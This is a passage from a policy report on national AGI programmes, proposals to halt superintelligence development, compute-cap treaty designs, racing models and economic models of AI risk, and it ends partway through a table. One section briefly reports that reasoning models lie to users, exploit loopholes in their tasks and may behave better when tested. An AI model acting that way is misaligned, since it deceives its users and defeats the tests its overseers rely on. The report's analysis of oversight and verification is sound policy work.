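South Korea has the clearest AGI research aim of these four. In January 2025 its science ministry announced plans for a programme of about ₩1 trillion (roughly $700 million) to develop core AGI technology. In a better-known and more practical project that year, the government chose five Korean teams to compete to build a national model, with a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading systems.

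Japan has had a similar aim since 2020 without using the term AGI. One goal of its Moonshot research programme is to develop, by 2050, robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and work alongside people. Such robots would need much of what most definitions of AGI require, along with physical skills that some definitions leave out. Japan's AI law of May 2025 promotes AI research in general.

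Britain's AI Security Institute mainly studies risk. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with an initial £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. But the government also promised to increase public research compute twentyfold by 2030, and researchers can use that compute to make AI more capable. In February 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing sites large enough to train the biggest models. These sites could help a European company build AGI, but that is not the fund's purpose.

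### Aims and budgets

Funding for these aims is smaller and less certain than the language suggests. Beijing's 21 measures contain no budget. Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, reports a target of CNY300 billion, about $42 billion, for the city's core AI industries by 2025, but that is a target for the industry's size, not planned government spending. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the American commission did not name a sum either.

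The Genesis Mission has substantial funding, but how much of it is new is disputed. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports contributions from several federal agencies. Earlier, IFP, a science policy think tank, counted $320 million in awards and a further funding call for $294 million. Most of this came from the Energy Department's ordinary budget, and some of it went to work the department was already funding.

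The 2027 budget request suggests that the new work might displace other research. According to FedScoop, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and $7.1 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science. The Office of Science request is a 13% cut of about $1.1 billion, nearly the amount requested for the supercomputers. The two figures may be unrelated, and Congress might not agree to either request. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

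OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion in private spending over four years for Stargate, a hundred times the headline figure for Genesis. No government had published an AGI programme of comparable size by mid-2026, so governments that made AGI a national aim mostly supported companies or universities already pursuing it.

### "They will build it anyway"

Michael Kuiken, one of the American commissioners, summarised the case for a national programme to Axios (2025). AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", he said, so it was critical for the United States to get there first. On this view, a country that abstains still faces the dangers of AGI because others will build it.

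When the commission reported in November 2024, the public evidence that China's government was racing towards AGI was thin, consisting mainly of an ambiguous sentence from the Politburo, some municipal measures and two institutes. The commissioners had classified briefings, so they may have known more. The evidence that companies would continue is much stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good at step-by-step reasoning as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

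But DeepSeek's speed also weakens the argument that "they will build it anyway" when the leading country makes it. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so its rivals knew where to put their effort. If followers learn from the leader, they will probably slow down when it does, so an American decision to hold back would affect the date of AGI much more than a Portuguese one. The argument is therefore most accurate for countries too small to change the outcome.

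Another argument for inclusion is that a state without its own experts cannot test AI systems, write sensible rules for them or check that other countries are keeping an agreement. This argument is persuasive, but it does not require a state to build AGI. Britain started its testing body in 2023 with £100 million, far less than the cost of competing with OpenAI, and hired people who already knew how to work with the largest models. But such testing depends on companies granting access, and a company could refuse a government that has neither a large market nor anything else the company wants.

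Nuclear arms control offers an encouraging precedent for countries that abstain. Sweden gave up its bomb programme in the 1960s, but its seismologists still became leading experts on telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. In 1976 Sweden initiated the international expert group whose work later contributed to the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Limits on AI may be harder to verify, because training runs produce no seismic signal and companies hold much of the evidence.

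The Action Plan also says in its opening lines that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Engineers from the leading companies do shape technical standards, and the companies' products spread habits that others copy. But the European Union, which has few frontier developers, wrote rules for the most capable models that apply to anyone selling in its market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. The EU's influence came from its 450 million fairly rich customers, and most countries that might abstain from AGI research don't have a market like that.

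### A country that delays AGI by 18 days

An invented example shows how much one mid-sized country's abstention could delay AGI. Suppose AGI is five years away at the world's current pace, progress depends on the total amount of research, and a country that does 1% of that research stops. AGI would then take 5 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 5.05 years, a delay of about 18 days. If foreign companies hired half of the country's researchers, the delay would shrink to about nine days.

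Even an eighteen-day delay can matter because the stakes are large. Suppose each additional year of preparation lets safety researchers reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Eighteen days would then reduce it by 0.05 points, saving an expected 4 million lives in a population of 8 billion. But if AGI would prevent 10 million deaths a year from disease and accidents, the same delay would also mean about 500,000 people die whom AGI would have saved.

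On these assumptions, the delay saves eight lives for every one it loses, and a one-year delay has the same ratio. A country therefore can't use its small share of research to decide whether to abstain. If a one-year delay is worthwhile or harmful, so is a delay of 18 days, a twentieth of a year.

Continuing the research would save more lives than stopping if the country's influence, through better testing or a stronger position in negotiations, reduced the risk by more than about 0.044 percentage points, or 1 chance in 2,300. Nobody can measure an effect that small. The country might also avoid the choice by moving the same researchers from capability work to safety work. This would preserve the delay and probably much of the influence, but the country would lose any expertise that comes only from training very large models.

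### If every country reasons this way

If a hundred countries each did 1% of the world's AGI research, each could correctly calculate that stopping would delay AGI by only a few weeks. If all of them continued for that reason, they would build AGI even if they all preferred a world without it. The argument from rivals is therefore a poor guide to what countries should do together. It would also have justified programmes that nearly everyone now condemns, such as those for biological weapons.

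The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. President Nixon kept defensive research, much as a government might fund only safety work on AI. As predicted, the Soviet Union continued its programme in secret. The United States lost little by stopping, because it had nuclear weapons and germ weapons were unreliable on a battlefield. A country that gave up AGI while others pursued it might lose much more, since AGI could bring civilian benefits and perhaps a broad military advantage.

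Supporters of inclusion can reasonably reply that a bad collective result is a reason for governments to seek a mutual limit, like those in the treaty proposals of these years, but does not make it wise to stop alone. A country can take part in the research while negotiating for a halt, though its diplomats may struggle to persuade others that the offer is sincere.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such a race affects safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

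A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team is just as happy for its rival to win, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The safety level that teams choose depends on what they know about one another. It is never more than 1, and otherwise equals:

- *μ* ÷ (*ne*), if no team knows anyone's ability, including its own;
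- *c* ÷ (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), if each team knows only its own ability;
- the leader's lead in ability ÷ *e*, for the leading team, if everyone knows everything.

The formula for full information reflects the threat that the second-place team could overtake the leader by cutting safety. The leader has to reduce its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to its rival. If enmity is total, the leader's safety level can be no higher than the size of its lead, so a narrow lead is very dangerous.

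The table applies these formulas to teams with total enmity (*e* = 1) and abilities between 0 and 4. Ability therefore matters much more than cutting corners, which can add at most 1 to a team's score.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's ability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own ability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's ability | 23% | 45% |

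More teams and more information both increase the danger here, but not in every case. When teams are closer in ability and less hostile to each other, full information can be safer than private information, because a team with a clear lead knows that it can slow down. When teams know only their own ability and barely mind losing, adding a third team can reduce the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and so can be more cautious.

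A government that starts its own AGI project usually makes the race more dangerous by adding a team, while one that combines existing projects could in principle make it safer by reducing the number of teams. The commission's proposal might have done either, depending on whether its contracts united American companies or kept them competing. Either way, it would probably have increased enmity by presenting the project as a race against China.

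The result about information counts against Sarah Kreps's view that a more open race might be more stable. But the model deals with openness about ability, and its teams cannot make binding promises about safety. The game would be different if inspectors could verify that a rival was following a safety rule. The model also assumes that everyone understands how dangerous their choices are, while real teams may underestimate the danger and take more risk than it predicts.

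Officials have already made the trade that the model describes. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about military use of AI, not building AGI, but the reasoning is the same, and speed in one is likely to encourage speed in the other. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) treats competitive advantage in military AI as a priority, alongside superiority undersea and in space.

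### A national project as a target

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that rivals might also attack a national AGI project. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would face domination if the project succeeded, or a shared catastrophe if its builders lost control, so they would have good reason to stop it. They could start with espionage, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centres.

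The three authors call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They believe it already exists, and that China would be unlikely to let an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence go ahead unopposed. Schmidt's agreement is striking because he chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had called for AGI "moonshots" only two months earlier.

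The paper supports including AI in national strategy. It recommends that the United States make more chips at home, bring AI into its armed forces and keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. It opposes an open bid for superintelligence by a single country, so its argument applies mainly to the United States and China and hardly at all to South Korea.

This kind of deterrence works only if both sides can tell when a limit has been crossed. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a research breakthrough may consist of a few hundred lines of code, and a rival might not learn of it until the decisive system was running. A false alarm could also lead a government to attack a project that was years from success. Sabotage might delay the developers by only a few months if they had copies of their models elsewhere.

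It is also unclear how much leaving the work to companies reduces the danger. If China feared an American superintelligence, it would have reason to fear one from OpenAI too. A state project would make an attack more likely because it would have an openly hostile purpose and closer ties to the military, but it could also be better protected against spies than most companies are.

### AGI as the wrong goal

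All of these arguments assume that AGI would be valuable, even if dangerous. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues dispute this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that pursuing AGI has its own opportunity cost because it draws money and talent away from better research. The more usual complaint is that excluding AGI means losing its benefits.

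Besides the illusion of agreement that Mitchell has described, the paper identifies several ways in which the goal of AGI harms research. In what it calls the "goal lottery", a goal wins support because it suits investors or current hardware, regardless of its scientific or social merit. "Generality debt" builds up when researchers rely on a vague promise of generality and put off deciding what a system is for and how to test it. The vagueness also encourages bad science, because nobody can design an experiment to show that a project has failed to approach AGI. The paper recommends specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for the people whom AI affects.

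The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, focuses on who holds power. In *Artificial Power* (2025), Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West call AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If a machine is about to cure diseases and solve climate change, objections to its electricity use, its effects on workers or the size of the companies building it seem petty. On their account, a government that adopts AGI as a national aim would be endorsing a sales pitch.

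Supporters of AGI can draw on recent results in mathematics for a good answer to scientific objections. In 2024 Google DeepMind used specialised systems to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with general language models that worked in ordinary prose. In mathematics, then, pursuing generality worked better than careful work on a narrow problem. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a counterexample from biology. Its developers had a precise goal and a clear test, and two of them won a share of a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

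People can also organise useful work around a vague goal. When the United States declared war on cancer in 1971, nobody could say exactly what success would mean. The campaign missed its more optimistic targets but paid for much of the basic biology behind later treatments. However, cancer researchers could at least count how many patients survived, and AGI still has no measure as widely accepted.

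Whether AGI crowds out other research depends on who funds it. If OpenAI's investors withdrew from AGI, they would not fund disability research instead, so a government cannot redirect their money by criticising the goal. But a government does control its own grants, and it competes with companies for researchers and chips. A ministry that accepted the critique could fund work on specific problems, such as developing a better test for tuberculosis, and buy access to general models wherever they worked best. South Korea's planned trillion-won programme is harder to justify, because its sponsors would need to show that it would produce something the country could not buy from companies already building these systems.

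## March 2023 to August 2026: proposals to halt the research, and the replies

If one country achieves little by stopping alone, all countries could instead stop together. The first widely noticed attempt to bring this about was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and the signatories wanted more public money for technical safety work.

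Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the first 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory paused. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

The wording would have caused problems even if the laboratories had agreed. There is no unit for how "powerful" a model is, and nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The signatories also set a minimum length for the pause without saying what should happen if the safety rules were not ready in time.

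Later drafters dealt with the measurement problem by measuring compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (draft, November 2023) sets one compute threshold for a moratorium and another above which states must regulate developers. Both thresholds would fall as algorithms became more efficient. The draft would also require states to ban human-level AI and AGI outright, which the letter had not proposed.

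### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute launched a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Instead of the first appeal's six months, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project.

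The signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The Future of Life Institute later put the number of signatures at 134,015.

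The institute also published a US poll in which 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

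The Statement would prohibit less than a ban on AGI would. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so a company could still build a system that matched a well-educated adult at everything. (The announcement has a broader definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.) The two bans might be hard to separate in practice, because companies don't have a distinct method for building superintelligence, and an AGI that could do AI research might help to produce it quickly. A government enforcing the Statement would have to stop developers at some point short of superintelligence, but the Statement does not specify that point.

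The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that this was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. It is still a prohibition, but developers could lift it by meeting a burden of proof. As with the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, nobody has specified how much proof would be enough. The proposal also requires the public's consent, and it is unclear which country's public would have to give it.

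Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Tegmark in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the Marketing AI Institute, his central question is how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Ball thinks the prohibition would therefore lead to an official institution for building it, run by governments that already have armies and police.

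A regulator can license a nuclear reactor before it is built because physicists can predict how it will behave and engineers can test its parts. Nobody has a comparable theory for a system much cleverer than the people testing it, so Ball's question is a serious difficulty for the first condition. But someone who believes that no evidence could show superintelligence to be safe also has a reason not to build it.

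### The draft agreement of November 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Their main target is superintelligence, but the treaty would also prohibit most AGI capability research, because they want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

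The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold vetoes on its council. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court could hardly test a system against that definition, so the working rules count the arithmetic operations used in training:

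| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the coalition grants an exemption, for instance for medical technology or safety evaluations |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

Companies had already trained many models with more compute than these limits allow. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was near the state of the art, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could go on using those models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because later algorithms will get more out of the same compute.

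To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would then track new chips from the factory. Such tracking is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

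The last step is to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires far more data to pass between chips than running one does, so slow connections would let a company serve its customers but prevent it from training a new large model.

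The figure of 16 chips comes from the training limits. Running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone hiding a cluster of that size could therefore reach 10²² operations, the threshold for monitored training, in a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban.

### Why the draft also restricts research

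Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less compute. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites;
- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

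States could not fund, publish or teach whatever the coalition classed as prohibited. They would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that had previously done AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development.

They rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and the small unmonitored cluster could train it in a week. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by an estimated factor of about seven. Scattered training is on the list because ten hidden clusters that worked together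 perfectly could reach the forbidden limit in ten weeks, instead of the two years one cluster would take.

If these estimates are roughly right, a cap on compute without limits on research would work for only a few years. It might still be worth having, but Scher and colleagues think researchers may need decades to align AI with its makers' goals.

They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and concede that the world would forgo some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They accept that neither the United States nor China was willing to sign in 2025, so they propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

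### Objections to the draft

The boundary around forbidden research is vague. The draft permits work on specific applications, including "scientific discovery", as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. But in mathematics, general language models have matched or beaten specialised systems, so a researcher with a permitted purpose might have a good reason to use a forbidden method. A division of the coalition's technical body would settle such cases. It could also redraw the boundary in response to new discoveries, but a doctoral student could then not be sure that a thesis begun legally would still be legal a year later. The problem is smaller for medium-sized training runs, where a list of approved methods makes clear what is allowed.

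The strictest rules would harm open science the most. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for secrecy, including the 1946 law that made nuclear-weapons data secret from the moment anyone produced it and the classification of encryption as a military item until 1996. The encryption example is awkward for their case, because the United States relaxed those controls and strong encryption now protects ordinary online payments. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can impose such a rule, not that it will work. They also hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", which seems optimistic for a ban on improving chip manufacture, because the factories that make AI chips also make phone processors.

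Evasion is easier to judge, because Scher and colleagues say where their scheme is weakest. They think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become "quite difficult" below 100. The scheme's limit is 16. A few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice. Governments may also refuse to let rivals into military data centres. The draft's last resort is sabotage or a military strike, including against countries that never signed. The threat might deter an open violation, but it would not stop one that nobody has detected.

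The scheme would give governments a great deal of power, and most of it would go to two of them. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people at a private company might control an obedient superintelligence and could use it to dominate everyone else. Their reply depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon and obeying its owners. If it is still far off, governments would gain new powers to monitor researchers with little benefit.

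Finally, the proposed agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the halt open to debate. They suggest two conditions: a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

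### Can safety research do without capability research?

Lifting the halt would depend on progress in alignment, so it matters whether researchers could make that progress while capability research was forbidden. The same question applies, on a smaller scale, to a national strategy that funds safety but excludes AGI work.

Opponents of exclusion argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, because a model must be able to plan before it can scheme, and to recognise a test before it can behave better during tests than outside them. Scher and colleagues inadvertently support this argument when they cite recent models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks as evidence that alignment is hard. They cite especially "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers learned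 about these failures because companies had built the models. Safety researchers also need colleagues who know how to train large systems, and governments need their own experts to test them.

The argument is strongest if AI systems will have to do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI set up a team to automate alignment research in 2023 and later disbanded it, and Anthropic has a team with a similar aim. If people cannot solve alignment without help from something close to AGI, a halt before AGI would also stop the research meant to end it. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem or may be misaligned themselves, so the plan requires trusting systems that may not be trustworthy. This is a good reason not to count on automated research, but it does not show that people can solve alignment without it.

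Supporters of exclusion worry about the reverse, that safety research speeds up capabilities. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a way of teaching AI goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success, which brought a great deal of money into AGI.

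Other safety work produces much less capability as a by-product. Better security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and devices for monitoring chips do not make a model more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities. Scores on many of the tests rose closely with capability, though scores on some others did not. Where the two rise together, a company can easily present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Both sides can therefore find examples, and a ministry would do better to judge each project separately than to treat "safety research" as one thing.

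### Differential technological development

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed an approach to such cases that he called differential technological development. He argued that even if people cannot permanently prevent a technology, they can influence which technologies arrive first, and that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against the danger. For AGI, that means trying to develop reliable methods of control before building the systems that need them.

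Safety research that produces capability progress as a by-product may therefore still leave the world better prepared, even if it speeds up AGI a little. Suppose AGI needs another 100 units of capability research, and the world does 20 units of that and 6 units of safety research each year. AGI arrives in five years, after 30 units of safety work. Now suppose a government pays for 3 more units of safety research a year, each of which also produces one unit of capability progress. AGI arrives about eight months sooner, but after 39 units of safety work.

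In this example, the extra funding does harm only if each unit of safety work produces more than 3⅓ units of capability progress, which is the ratio of capability to safety research at the start (20 ÷ 6). The higher this ratio is, the more capability progress a safety project can produce and still help.

The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the harm of giving governments and courts eight fewer months to prepare. It also assumes that the same amount of safety work is equally useful at any time. If the most useful work is possible only on nearly finished systems, early funding achieves less than the example suggests. Training with human feedback may have exceeded the limit because of the investment that followed ChatGPT, but few safety projects have had a comparable effect.

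Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a related idea called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may stay cheaper than any defence. Even where defence wins in the end, as it might in cybersecurity, AI could for a dangerous period be able to attack systems that nobody has yet secured.

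For most countries, this favours funding safety research without capability research, as long as their researchers can study advanced models. Researchers can download models whose developers have released the weights, and governments can negotiate or legislate for access to others. Running a modest capability programme would not enable a ministry to examine OpenAI's unreleased models.

### "The Closing Window", August 2026

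A government unwilling to halt AGI research now might want to be able to do so later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against small steps that only keep this option open. It describes the situation as "already clearly out-of-hand" and says that waiting probably wouldn't make things much clearer in time. But it mentions that MIRI's governance researchers were working on such steps in case governments preferred them.

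In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. He rates some as reversible, such as political influence by AI companies or a refusal to accept inspections. The spread of chips to places where nobody can track them would be difficult to reverse. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need less training compute, and the creation, release and independent spread of a "catastrophically dangerous" model.

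He defines that last term broadly, to include a model that could cause a catastrophe, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. Creating one matters so much because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train it but only a few to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, so even an honest company could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted them all.

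Barnett argues that governments will probably not notice when they pass a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model is good enough at AI research to start a dangerous chain of improvements. He therefore recommends acting early, and considers the burden of doing so relatively small. That burden would fall unevenly, because keeping chip-making in a few countries would preserve their advantage over everyone else, and steering small buyers towards rented computing would help the largest cloud companies.

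His remedies are also not enough to solve the problem he describes. If creating a single catastrophically dangerous model could end the option of restraint, governments can preserve that option only by preventing anyone from creating one. Governments might learn from chip registers and better reporting that a company was about to train such a model, but they would still have to stop the company.

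This may already be a practical problem. Scher and colleagues could let people keep using existing models because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much on their own. Since then, AI has done a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A government that applied Barnett's definition strictly might conclude that the time for restraint had come or already passed.

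### "Radical Optionality", April 2026

Winter and Bullock, who oppose treaty bans, also want governments to prepare before they know what they will need to do. Their essay *Radical Optionality* asks states to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that institutions take years to build.

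The word "radical" refers to the budget, since they think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on this preparation. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the remaining 5% could justify its cost many times over. This argument is persuasive for hiring 50 more model testers, but it is a poor guide to choosing between measures because it would justify nearly all of them. Their real limit is that the measures should have a negligible effect on innovation.

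Barnett's proposals overlap with theirs, but the two plans would give a national strategy different priorities:

| Area | Barnett | Winter and Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Find existing stocks, require new chips to report their location, and limit the spread of chip-making equipment | Voluntary security standards across the AI supply chain |
| Information from companies | Compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, with resident inspectors as an option | Published safety policies and confidential reports, followed by outside audits |
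| Technical work | Monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use, even when a state tries to defeat it | Government testing of models, and support for independent testers |
| Other countries | Exchanges between the United States and China on data centres and capabilities | Sharing test results with close allies |

Both would protect whistleblowers, and neither would immediately stop capability research. Winter and Bullock also propose better pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.

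They also want legal definitions that regulators can update. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released R1 after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature could pass another bill.

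Officials with greater capacity might be tempted to use it too soon or for the wrong purpose. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials appeared to misuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in contract negotiations. They prefer measures like model testing, which help a government protect its citizens without making it much easier for the government to threaten them. However, a government with excellent testers and no emergency powers might see a disaster coming and have no lawful way to act in time.

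Winter and Bullock think a treaty prohibiting frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so they recommend their measures even to people who want a ban. Someone who wants to be able to impose a halt later would still need something from Barnett's list, because even skilled officials could not enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips were.

The two plans also rest on different expectations about how much warning governments will get. Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on regulating until "it becomes clear that regulation is needed", while Barnett thinks this may become clear only when it is too late. If dangerous abilities appear gradually, in models that outsiders can test, Winter and Bullock's approach could avoid much needless regulation. If they appear suddenly, in a model that a company is using privately to improve its successors,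 a government following that approach could be well informed about every other model but unaware of the dangerous one.

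## 2023 to 2026: economists' models of how fast to proceed

People on both sides of the dispute over a halt mostly made verbal arguments about whether AGI's benefits outweighed its dangers. From 2023, economists weighed the two mathematically. Their answers range from running dangerous AI for 40 years to never switching it on, sometimes within a single paper, depending on a few inputs that are very hard to measure.

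### Jones's dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. But each year of running the AI carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses only how many years, *T*, to run it. With growth rate *g* and yearly risk *δ*, consumption ends up exp(*gT*) times as high as it started, and humanity survives with probability exp(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

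In a model by Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, each additional year of running AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. The model defines *v* as the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, so society should stop when *v* reaches *g* ÷ *δ*. In the United States *v* is about 6, because standard estimates value a year of life at about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

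As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar. How fast it rises depends on *γ* (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. At *γ* = 1, or logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

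In the main case, Jones assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so society stops when *v* reaches 10. In the table, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| *γ* | Value of a year of life, *v* | *c* when *v* = 10 | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
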